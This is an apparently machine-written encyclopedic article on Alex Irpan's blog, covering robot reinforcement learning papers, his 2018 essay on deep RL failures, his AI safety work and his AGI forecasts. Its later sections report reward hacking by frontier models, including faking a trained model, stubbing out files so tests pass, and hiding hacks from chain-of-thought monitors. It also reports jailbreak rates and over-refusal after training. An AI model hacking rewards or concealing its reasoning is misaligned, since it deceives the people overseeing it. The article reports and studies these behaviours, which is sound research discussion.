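# Sorta Insightful: Alex Irpan's blog on deep reinforcement learning and AGI timelines

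## Alex Irpan, the blog and the robotics research behind it

Sorta Insightful is the personal blog of Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Irpan started it on 18 August 2015, writes it in free time and has no plans to turn it into a business. Its subjects include machine learning, puzzlehunts (team contests in solving linked puzzles), the economy of the virtual-pet game Neopets and the fandom of the cartoon My Little Pony. Most readers know it for a few long essays on AI, especially a 2018 essay on the failings of deep reinforcement learning, which Irpan (2023) called "by far my most popular" on the blog's about page. The blog is otherwise small. In the tenth-anniversary post of August 2025, Irpan counted six posts and 93 hours of writing over the past year, down from nine posts and 139 hours the year before. A post on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had drawn 5,230 views,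 and none of the other five had reached a thousand. In *eleven years*, Irpan (2026) reported 51 hours of writing and another six posts, most of them about AI, for the following year.

Alex Irpan graduated in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, joined Google through its AI residency programme and worked on robot learning there for eight years. Most of the blog's technical opinions grew out of that work. In July 2024 Irpan moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team. Irpan is still usually described as a robotics researcher, probably because the blog's about page, last updated in August 2023, gives the old job. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) explains why Irpan joined, in a personal capacity, a court brief on behalf of OpenAI and Google employees, so Irpan was evidently still at Google in March 2026.

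### Learning by reward, by label and by imitation

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that learns to lift objects out of a bin. The arm works in short steps. At each step it receives an observation, which consists of a colour image from a camera over its shoulder, the height of the gripper and whether the gripper is open. A policy, which is a learned rule that maps observations to actions, then selects an action. The action can move the gripper in three dimensions, rotate it, open or close it, or end the attempt. After at most 20 steps, a reward function gives a score of 1 if the gripper holds an object above a set height and 0 if it does not, with 0.05 deducted for each earlier step to encourage faster grasps.

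Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error on scores like these. The arm makes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, without anyone specifying where to hold a bottle. In deep RL, a deep neural network chooses the actions or estimates their value.

Learning from labelled data is easier than reinforcement learning (RL) because each training example comes with its correct answer, and the examples stay the same whatever the network does. An RL agent gets only a score, often at the very end, and has to work out which of its moves earned it. Its behaviour also determines what data it sees, so a robot arm that never touches an object receives only scores of zero.

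Imitation learning is closer to learning from labels. A person steers the arm by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action for each camera image. This works from the start and needs no reward function. But Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, with Irpan as third author, pointed out in *Q-Transformer* (2023) that the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy, and that the robot cannot improve from experience it gathers alone.

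### From simulated grasps to fleets of robots

Attempts on real hardware are slow, so in an early grasping paper, *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to reduce the need for them. Irpan was one of three equal first authors. The team used about 8 million simulated samples. A network learned from labelled attempts to predict whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp, and a hand-written routine used those predictions to steer the arm, so the method was not strictly RL. When the team trained the network only on plain simulated images, the real arms succeeded 23.5% of the time, because rendered images differ from photographs in many small ways.

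The remedy, GraspGAN, trains two networks against each other. A generator alters simulated images to look real, while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from photographs. Extra penalties stop the generator from moving the arm or the objects, since that would make the grasp labels wrong. Grasp success rose to 63.4% without any real-world labels, about the level that 939,777 labelled real samples gave on their own. Adding simulation to 188,094 real samples gave 68.5%, against 67.7% for all 9.4 million real samples alone, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 50-fold reduction in real samples. In the label-free experiment, the generator was still trained on some 9 million real images, so the method saved labelling but not robot time.

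QT-Opt, a year later, went the other way and paid for real experience. Seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, about 800 robot hours. The method learns a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In its basic form, training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the discount factor γ sets how heavily later rewards count. Value therefore passes back from the successful lift to the moves that led to it. To choose a movement, the system scores 64 candidates with the Q-function, keeps the best six, draws a new batch around those and repeats.

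On objects absent from training, the arms succeeded in 96% of attempts, against 78% for an earlier self-supervised method by Sergey Levine and colleagues. They also did things no one had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. Training on the stored attempts alone gave 87% success, and another 28,000 attempts by the improving policy raised it to 96%. On a harder test, emptying a cluttered bin in 30 attempts, the lead over the older method was smaller, at 76% to 72%. Kalashnikov and colleagues had shown that deep RL could work on real robots, though learning this one skill took more than half a million attempts.

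Q-Transformer tried to keep the benefits of RL without collecting new experience during training, an approach called offline RL. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and treats the parts, or dimensions, of an action somewhat like words in a sentence, estimating their value one at a time. An action with eight dimensions and ten settings for each has 100 million possible combinations, but the network only has to score 80 settings if it takes the dimensions in turn. Training also lowers the estimated value of any action missing from the data, so that the network does not overvalue moves that nobody has tried.

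The training set held about 38,000 successful demonstrations and 20,000 failed autonomous attempts. Across 72 tasks of three kinds, Q-Transformer reached an average success rate of 56%, against 25% for RT-1, an imitation-learning system that used only the demonstrations. Those averages give each kind of task equal weight. Weighting the paper's figures by the number of tasks instead gives roughly 66% against 42%, still a clear win for Q-Transformer. A second comparison, on a larger dataset with about 115,000 successes, matters more for the direction of the field. RT-1 reached 82% there and Q-Transformer 88%. Chebotar and colleagues trained each model only once at that scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a narrower gap makes sense because RL's ability to learn from failures helps less when a team has plenty of good demonstrations.

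Many robotics teams moved from reinforcement learning (RL) to imitation learning. Irpan recalled in August 2024 that RL had once been a dominant approach in robot learning because it gave the highest success rates, but imitation methods were easier to debug and showed promising results sooner. RL's main appeal is that it can surpass its teachers, but Irpan wrote that "Exceeding human ability is not the current bottleneck of robot learning."

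The other change was the arrival of large pretrained models, which learn to predict large amounts of unlabeled text or other data before being adapted to a task. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used such models to direct a fleet of robots. The author list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show Irpan's role. He and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan were the corresponding authors, and the contributions table credits only those two with every kind of work, including leadership. Each robot drove to a spot with objects, where a vision-language model described the scene and a language model proposed tasks. A further prompt discarded unsuitable tasks and assigned the others to a human operator, a scripted picking routine or RT-2, a pretrained model that outputs robot actions.

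Over seven months, 53 robots collected 77,000 episodes in four office buildings. More than 20 robots ran at peak times, and each person watched three to five. Human operators succeeded in 82% of their episodes, the script in 21% and RT-2 in 4.7%. The team found that RT-2 did so badly because the rooms and objects differed too much from its training data.

The system also had a "robot constitution", a written list of rules for the language model, such as leaving people, animals and sharp objects alone. The team tested it in scenes they had stocked with such hazards. With a plain prompt, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. This rose to 70% with the constitution in the prompt, and to 83% when the filter that screened the tasks used it too. On ordinary scenes, the filter caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues therefore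 kept human oversight and conventional safety controls on the robots.

### "The Tragedies of Reality Are Coming for You"

At a machine learning conference in 2023, someone told Irpan that robotics was the field they would shut down to fund something else, because it moved too slowly. Irpan replied in a July 2024 post, "The Tragedies of Reality Are Coming for You", agreeing that robotics was slow but arguing that this was because roboticists can do very little without running into hard problems that other fields would run into later.

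Irpan reasons that programmers can usually ignore the physical machine because decades of engineering have hidden it beneath layers of abstraction. A file can sit on three devices, for example, without anyone thinking about voltages. Robots get much less of this protection. Irpan borrowed a comparison from the roboticist Benjamin Holson, who describes the physical world as one enormous piece of "global mutable state", meaning data that any part of a program can change at any moment. Good programmers avoid such state, but a robot has to work inside it, with unreliable sensors and motors that only approximately follow commands. Any software that reads from the world or acts on it has the same problems, and also has to deal with people who want to make it fail.

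Two game-playing systems serve as evidence. Programs for the board game Go had been stronger than any human for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues used an automated adversary to find a pattern of play that beat them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the pattern from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked bot without computer help. The same player even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's system beat the reigning world champions, but after OpenAI opened it to the public, one team found a strategy that won ten games in a row.

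Irpan conceded that robustness had not been a top-level objective for either system. Both cases show that a program can beat the best players in normal play and still lose to someone who searches for a weakness. They are little evidence of how often a language model will fail in ordinary use, and on that question Irpan relied on similarities between language models and robotics. Developers complained that training runs were too expensive to reproduce, as roboticists had for a decade. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had kept giving a wrong release date for the film *Avatar 2*, and later attempts to reproduce the error failed because its search now returned news stories about it. Users swapped theories about why ChatGPT had become worse, much as robotics teams do when a success rate drops overnight.

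Irpan notes in the post that the resemblance is limited. Code and data are much easier to copy than robots, so language models could meet every problem on Irpan's list and still improve much faster than robots did. Irpan's main worry was that society would become bad at judging when a model can really do what a demonstration suggests. A polished demonstration doesn't show how many attempts it took or how well the result carries over to new conditions, and as models improve, the apparent ability will sometimes be real. Irpan expected roboticists to have a head start in judging this.

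### The move to AI safety

A month later Irpan announced the change of job. Part of the reason was having spent eight years on one team and being curious whether a switch would work. Other reasons followed from the July post. Irpan had always been interested in how agents choose good actions, and software agents built on language models looked likely to arrive before general-purpose robots. RL was also finding new uses in language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a pretrained model against a reward learned from people's preferences.

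The case for safety research starts with a well-known problem in machine learning, which is that systems often optimise a different objective from the one their designers have in mind. The real goal may be hard to describe, or a substitute may be easier to optimise, as when engineers who want a classifier to make few mistakes train it on a smoother measure of error. A system can also behave well on everything its developers tested and badly on a case they missed, because the training data fit more than one solution. At present people handle these problems by carefully inspecting results, trying small examples and asking whether the measurements can be trusted.

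Irpan doubted that such methods would keep working for systems that produce output people cannot judge, or millions of items a second. The argument depends on this doubt, because someone who expects the common sense of current models to grow along with their abilities will see much less need for new kinds of supervision. Irpan thought it possible but unlikely that this would happen, or that regulation like that for food and drugs would catch the rare mistakes. Irpan also accepted instrumental convergence, the thesis that a sufficiently capable system may come to protect its own existence without being trained to, because it cannot pursue most goals once it is switched off.

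In the post, Irpan puts the risk of catastrophe at around 2%. Irpan reached this figure by estimating how likely transformative AI is by a given date and, if it exists, how likely it is to pursue goals of its own, then to seek power, then to succeed. Multiplying these probabilities gives a small result even when each one is moderate. Four steps at 38% each, for instance, come to about 2%. Irpan did not publish the individual figures, so readers can't tell which step keeps the total low, and doubling any one of them would double the result. The estimate is best read as an explanation of a career choice, since Irpan thought even a 2% risk of disaster was worth working on.

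Irpan raised the awkward objection that safety research has often made AI more capable. Work on RLHF led to ChatGPT, and better tests gave developers better targets to train towards. Irpan had once hoped that releasing AI products for low-stakes uses would produce safety, because companies need models that do what users want. After watching the market for a while, Irpan concluded that companies solve the problems that block profits and leave the hard ones. Irpan also said that only later actions could settle the charge that safety work is insincere.

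### Consistency training

In October 2025, as part of Irpan's new job, Irpan, Turner and colleagues published *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The paper addresses two familiar faults of language models. A sycophantic model may give the right answer until the user mentions preferring a wrong one. A model vulnerable to jailbreaks may refuse a dangerous request until someone wraps it in a role-play. In both cases the model already behaves well on the plain version of the prompt, so the plain version can supply the training data.

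The team compared two ways of doing this. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT), which was new, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. It minimises the average of

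‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ holds the activations of the original model on the clean prompt and h those of the model in training on the wrapped prompt. The average covers all layers, but only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy, but BCT was far stronger against jailbreaks. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks in one test set, ClearHarm, from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, 5.7% of attacks succeeded against the BCT model, which answered 75.5% of the harmless requests, while 38.1% succeeded against the ACT model, which answered 88.3%. The harmless sets were small (86 and 105 prompts) and unlike normal traffic. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding examples of acceptable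 requests to the training data would undo much of the increase in refusals, but they did not test this. They also reported that they had wrongly expected training on activations either to fail outright or to beat training on outputs by a wide margin.

Consistency training helps only if the behaviour it copies is good. The team had kept only jailbreak prompts whose plain versions the model already refused, and warned that without such care the method could make a model consistently unsafe. Later work by others gives the warning some support. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that in experiments, consistency training reliably reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, but consistently made sycophancy worse. The proposed explanation is that consistency training strengthens steady behaviour, including bad behaviour,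 and that sycophancy is steady while reward hacking varies a good deal from one model to another.

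## The 2018 essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) opens with a remark Irpan once made on Facebook. Whenever people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan told them it couldn't, adding, "I think this is right at least 70% of the time." The essay's thesis is narrower than its title suggests. Irpan was criticising how deep RL behaved in practice in February 2018, on the large problems that drew publicity and funding, and was not confident that the criticism applied to simpler kinds of RL. Irpan also expected deep RL to work eventually and wanted more people to join the field, but was concerned that newcomers read about the successes while researchers rarely published their far more frequent failures.

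### How deep RL failed

Deep RL needed enormous amounts of experience. The usual benchmark was a set of Atari video games, where researchers rescale each score so that random play counts as 0 and human play as 100%. Rainbow DQN, a 2017 system that combined several improvements to the original deep Q-network (DQN), took 18 million frames to bring its median score over 57 games up to the human level. Irpan calculated that this is about 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games that most people pick up in minutes. It was still a large advance, since the previous record holder had needed 70 million frames and the original DQN had not reached the human level after 200 million. Simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though they received the exact positions of their joints and had no images to interpret. Needing this much experience matters little where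 a computer can generate it easily, but Irpan thought that it couldn't for most real problems.

Simpler methods often beat deep RL when a good simulator was available. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one, easily outscored DQN on Atari. In 2012, Tassa and colleagues made simulated robots move by calculating the right actions almost in real time, with no training. Irpan thought the results compared well with those of a 2017 DeepMind project that trained its running robots on 64 parallel workers for over 100 hours. He conceded that both comparisons were unfair, because the planning methods could use the simulator to predict the effect of each move and the RL agents could not, but this doesn't matter to someone who just wants the task done. The argument for planning over RL does lose its force where nobody has an accurate simulator, and RL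 is also most expensive there.

Rewards were hard to design because a reward function has to capture what the designer wants and still be learnable. A sparse reward, given only for finishing the task, is often so rare that the agent learns nothing. A shaped reward also gives credit for partial progress, which gives the agent more to exploit. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used, an agent could score more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Popov and colleagues wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face to encourage lifting. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. At Salesforce, a text summariser trained with RL got the best score on an automatic measure of summary quality while writing broken fragments, and the company used a different model.

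Irpan regarded such reward hacking as the exception. More often, an agent settled early on a mediocre behavior and stuck with it. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its speed, and in one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guessed that the agent first learned from random movements that falling forward earned more reward than standing still. Once it fell forward reliably, it would have learned that a burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward. After that, pushing along upside down would have been easier to learn than getting up and running. An agent has to explore enough to get past its first bad habit without collecting useless data. Researchers had proposed ways to manage this tradeoff since the 1980s, but Irpan knew of none that worked everywhere.

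Even a successful policy might work only under the conditions it was trained in. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in five runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Agents from the same run moved towards each other and fired. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, this behaviour broke down. Irpan had seen something similar in work with Raghu and colleagues on a simple two-player game, where an agent trained against a perfect opponent did worse against an imperfect one.

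The last problem was instability. In the Pendulum task, one of the easiest continuous control tasks, an agent applies torque to hold a pendulum upright. Irpan ran the same code ten times with the same settings, and three of the runs failed. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," Irpan wrote. If ordinary supervised learning does no better than chance in 30% of runs, the programmer can be confident there is a bug. With RL, the cause could just as easily be poor settings or bad luck. Irpan had once spent six weeks reproducing an algorithm, a job that should have taken two or three. Henderson and colleagues had found that multiplying the reward by a constant could greatly change the results. Instability also makes sample inefficiency worse, because researchers have to repeat each long experiment with several seeds and many settings before they can trust it.

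### The conditions for success

Outside research, Irpan could find only two real uses of deep RL, both at Google: saving power in data centres and designing image classifiers. But there were enough research successes, such as AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, to compare. Irpan picked out five properties that made learning easier:

- The system can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Researchers have simplified the problem. OpenAI's bot at that time played only the early game, with one character, against a single opponent.
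- The agent can learn by self-play, competing against a copy of itself.
- The reward is clear, learnable and hard to game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- A reward that needs shaping is at least rich, which means that it comes often and soon after the action that earned it.

None of these is essential, but each helps. Irpan applied some of them to neural architecture search, in which Zoph and colleagues used RL to design neural networks. The agent proposes a design, the system trains a network with that design, and the reward is the network's validation accuracy (its accuracy on examples kept out of training). After 12,800 networks, the agent was producing designs as good as the best then known.

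The case meets only some of the conditions. There is no self-play, and each attempt takes a lot of computation because it requires training a whole network. The reward compensates for this because it reflects even an improvement from 70% to 71%, and accuracy is what the researchers actually want. There was also evidence that such design choices affect performance almost independently, which makes it easier to tell which choice helped. Irpan thought these features explained why thousands of attempts were enough when other tasks needed millions.

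The list is a sensible guide to choosing problems, but Irpan based it only on successes, so it can't show how often projects with the same properties fail. In the boat race, experience was easy to generate and rewards were frequent, but training went wrong because the reward was easy to game. The fourth condition, that the reward be hard to game, probably matters more than its place in the list suggests.

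### Replies and later results

Two years later, Chen Tessler, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms had solved most of these problems. Tessler explicitly defined "works" to mean that it was no longer a major issue for some random seeds to succeed while many others failed completely. The claim mainly covers continuous control, where actions are quantities such as torque. Tessler partly credited running huge numbers of simulations in parallel, which generates experience faster but doesn't reduce how much an agent needs.

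Some of Tessler's own examples show how much still depended on tuning. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent effectively plans, roughly

1 / (1 − γ)

steps, so the customary value of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps. On one simulated robot, Hopper, that value worked best and higher ones made learning unstable. On another, Swimmer, the same algorithm needed to look further ahead. Tessler also took an algorithm with a record of failing completely on a simulated humanoid and brought it close to the best published results by adjusting its settings. The reply is a fair answer to the failed Pendulum runs, at least for a researcher with a fast simulator and time to tune. It is a weaker answer to someone who can afford only one training run on real equipment.

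Atari allows a more exact check on sample efficiency. The test researchers now use, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat human players on both mean and median score within that limit. Its median was 1.16 times the human score after 400,000 frames, while Rainbow needed 45 times as much experience. Wang, Liu and colleagues raised the median to 1.29 with *EfficientZero V2* (2024). *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the state of the art.

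Both versions of EfficientZero learn a model of the game and search through imagined moves before acting. Irpan had named model-based learning as one possible way forward, commenting that "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how." His suggestion to give the agent more to learn from than the reward has also helped. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained model-based agents to also predict sudden changes in what they observe, which improved their results by 10% to 45% across several benchmarks. BBF, the agent described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), has no learned model, yet in two hours it roughly matches what DQN achieved in 256.

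The 45-fold improvement compares results on different sets of games. Rainbow's median covered 57 games, while Atari 100k has 26 and leaves out those that demand advanced exploration or memory. EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports that 29 Atari games outside the 26 were significantly harder for BBF. The paper sets the field a goal of matching Rainbow's final performance within two hours.

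Recent work suggests that progress is now slower and takes more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 of human level, measured as the average of the middle half of the results, but training took about eight times as much computation. They ran every agent at a setting that uses less computation than the one that gives BBF its best results. A single network enlarged to a similar size scored only 0.72, probably because it overfitted. Feigenbaum and colleagues still describe the need for data as a significant barrier wherever data is costly or risky to collect.

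Instability also persists under these limits. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that a new Q-learning method of the same name averaged 13 on the game Freeway over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25. An interval that wide suggests that some runs learned the game and others learned almost nothing, much like the Pendulum runs of 2018. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still treats stable learning as a research problem. Irpan's complaint about random seeds has therefore held up much better than his 83-hour figure, which is badly out of date.

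### Irpan's list of futures and the rise of language models

The largest change came from RLHF. Irpan ended the essay with nine developments that might make deep RL work, and two of them together come close to describing RLHF. One was to use RL only for fine-tuning after supervised learning, as the first version of AlphaGo did, so that the agent starts with reasonable behaviour instead of random movements. The other was to learn the reward function from data. Irpan cited a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a reward learned from human ratings was easier to learn from than the original handwritten one.

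Later reasoning models still begin with pretraining but get more RL afterwards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the material used after pretraining, along with new RL techniques for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. Problems like these fit Irpan's conditions well. A model can attempt them any number of times, and a program can check a final answer or a formal proof, so the reward is clear even though it comes only at the end.

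Irpan had also hoped for good priors, meaning built-in expectations that save an agent from learning everything from scratch. Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, centred a similar criticism on this in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient later in 2018. He compared RL to playing a board game thousands of times without anyone explaining the rules, and argued that agents should start from prior experience and instructions. Irpan thought the prior might come from metalearning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones faster. He was right that deep RL lacked good priors, but they came mainly from pretraining on human text. A pretrained model already makes sensible attempts at a problem, so some succeed and RL can reinforce them. This solves much of the exploration problem that left HalfCheetah on its back, though only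 for tasks that people have written about.

Reward design has improved least. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI asked a reasoning model in training to repair code until all its tests passed, and in one case the model replaced a missing software library and 19 other files with dummy versions. The evaluation organisation METR asked o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1, to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, o1-preview copied the reference model and added random noise so that the copy would look trained. METR also found that the later model o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of all its task attempts.

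The Lego policy learned to tip the block over by trial and error, without representing what its designers wanted. Newer models often reason about how a program will score them and then choose to cheat. In 2018, Irpan thought reward hacking was rarer than plain failure, which made sense for agents that could barely learn the task but fits much less well now that models are good enough to find the loopholes. The post's author suspects that heavy RL is partly responsible, since nearly all the examples come from models that had a lot of it. The author accepts that greater ability is another explanation, and the examples can't separate the two because those models were also the most capable of their time.

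### The sequel on o1

Irpan took up this worry in December 2024, in a post on o1. OpenAI had trained o1 with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering, and Irpan expected other developers to follow because the economics were attractive. In the board game Hex, the researcher Andy Jones had found that a system could make up for ten times less computation in training by using 15 times more during play. This is an excellent trade, because training takes far more computation than answering a single query. Irpan expected a much worse trade-off on messier problems, but thought any serious researcher would at least try it.

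The safety argument compares two hypothetical AGI systems of equal ability. Developers train one mainly by supervised learning, with a little RL at the end, and the other by a little supervised learning followed by a large amount of RL and search. Irpan guessed that the first would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, that is, to pursue the goals its developers intend. He based the figure on intuition rather than calculation, and it describes only relative odds, so both systems could be safe or both dangerous. The rest of the post depends only on the weaker claim that people could supervise the first system much more easily.

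Irpan gave two main reasons. A model that has learned mostly by imitating human text probably makes decisions somewhat more like a human, and its chain of thought, though sometimes misleading, is useful to a supervisor. A system trained mostly by RL depends on how well its reward function expresses what the developers want, which was the weak point in 2018. Irpan thought RLHF had gone well largely because it changed models so little. It normally includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output drifts from that of the original supervised model.

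Heavier RL might also make the reasoning unreadable. Users had reported that o1's summarised reasoning sometimes switched into Chinese or Sanskrit for no clear reason. Irpan recalled a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two agents learned to divide up a set of items by negotiating in English. After too much RL, their messages turned into nonsense, because the reward depended on the division and not on the English. Irpan speculated that o1 switched languages because of a pressure to be brief. To refer to 25 objects in five colours and five shapes, a speaker can memorise 25 one-letter names, or learn ten one-letter names for the colours and shapes and use two letters each time. People find the second system easier to remember. A model with plenty of memory and a limit on the length of its reasoning benefits more from the first, which looks like a private code to anyone else.

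A later experiment complicates Irpan's trust in the KL penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty still learned to cheat, but wrote chains of thought that appeared to show them solving the problem honestly. Other kinds of misbehaviour were less common with the penalty than without it. But a penalty that keeps a model's text close to human writing can evidently leave it readable but misleading, which is harder for a supervisor to notice than a sudden switch into Sanskrit.

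Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, provides a more direct measurement. It uses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total hacking did grow by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the drop.

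This supports Irpan's general concern that RL can stop a supervisor from seeing what a model is doing, but the mechanism differs from the one in the o1 post. The model didn't need a private code because it could leave out the incriminating part. The cause is also easier to avoid than a general pressure towards brevity, because developers can choose not to grade the reasoning.

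## The AGI forecasts of 2015, 2020 and 2024 and the reasons for them

Irpan has made three forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Progress from compute / from ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 | 50% / 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 | 65% / 35% |
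| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% / 20% |

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. Irpan chose this definition because it concerns AGI's effect on society and leaves open how the system works. The last column gives the estimated shares of progress towards AGI that come from compute (the computing power that lets developers enlarge existing models) and from better algorithms. Irpan called the split a "horrid simplification", since new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas.

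In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) wrote that he chose the years by gut feeling. He said readers could make their own adjustments and that the useful part was why his thinking had changed. He doesn't appear to have published new dates since January 2024, and he gave none in his post on o1 that December (Irpan, 2024). His anniversary posts in 2025 (Irpan, 2025) and 2026 each list a year's writing, and none of the listed titles announces a revision, though he remarks in the 2026 post that AI shows no obvious signs of slowing down.

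### Why the dates moved in 2020

Part of the 2020 revision came from greater uncertainty, not from a belief that AGI was closer. Research had surprised Irpan more often than he thought it should, and in both directions. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected and deep RL a little faster, while transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task to speed up another, had improved more slowly. He concluded that he had been too confident and widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. The 2015 dates were also oddly spaced, with five years between 10% and 50% and 20 between 50% and 90%. The 2020 gaps are ten and 25 years. Greater uncertainty can explain the earlier 10% date, but not why the 50% date also became earlier.

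An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, supplied one reason. Yudkowsky suggested that some researchers dismiss AGI because they see how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools, and forget that the tools will improve. Irpan decided that he had made this mistake. For a roboticist, computer vision is a tool, and its improvement had driven much of the recent progress in robot learning. Programming libraries, debugging skills and data management had improved too, and such gains multiply. Ten separate improvements of 1.26 times each give

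1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10

so a field can become ten times more productive without a breakthrough. This holds only if every gain carries through to the final result. Irpan himself guessed that coding twice as fast yields about 1.5 times as much research, which is what one would expect if coding took up two-thirds of a researcher's time. He took a few years off the forecast for better tools.

Irpan had also expected a shortage of labels to hold the field back. A team can train a model ten times larger without hiring ten times as many people, but labelling ten times as much data takes roughly ten times the human work. Reward functions had the same drawback, because someone has to check that the agent isn't gaming them. How severe the shortage would be depended on how quickly data needs grow with model size. Two papers on scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, gave very different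 estimates of that growth.

Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that for image classification, the right model size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.573. Turned around, this means that a model ten times larger needs

10^(1/0.573) ≈ 56

times as many images. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) studied language models and recommended that data grow as model size to the power 0.74, which gives

10^0.74 ≈ 5.5

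times as much text. Irpan's post puts the lower figure at 4 and settles on a range of 4 to 50. Some of the gap comes from comparing pictures with text, since the exponent that Hestness and colleagues found for language, about 0.72, implies 25 times as much data. Irpan explained the gap by how long each team trained its models. Hestness and colleagues trained theirs until they stopped improving, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that a fixed amount of compute goes further on a very large model trained briefly.

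Even if a model ten times larger needed only four times as many labels, that would be a lot of labelling. Unsupervised learning avoids this problem because it needs no labels. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 mostly on text from the web, without anyone checking each sentence. A labelled example is still more useful than an unlabelled one, but a team can collect far more unlabelled examples for the same effort. In 2020, Irpan thought these methods were still far from good enough, but closer than he had expected.

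In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind changed the estimate of data needs again. They found, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, that data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text. For a given training budget, developers should therefore train a smaller model on more data. Looking back in January 2024, Irpan thought this had made models much faster to run but not much more capable, and did not change the forecast dates because of it. A company that expects millions of queries has reason to train a small model for even longer than the Chinchilla paper recommends, because a smaller model saves money on every answer. The paper also made data a tighter constraint than Kaplan's formula had suggested, and by 2024 Irpan considered data a harder question than model size.

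Irpan had already changed his forecast dates before people began experimenting with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but their results prompted the post. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks if a user phrased them as text to continue. The examples of code generation interested Irpan most. He thought a version five times better could make routine programming far more productive and might speed up AI research. Automated searches for better model designs, for example, can only try options that a person has thought of and written code for. A program that writes such code on request would make adding options much quicker.

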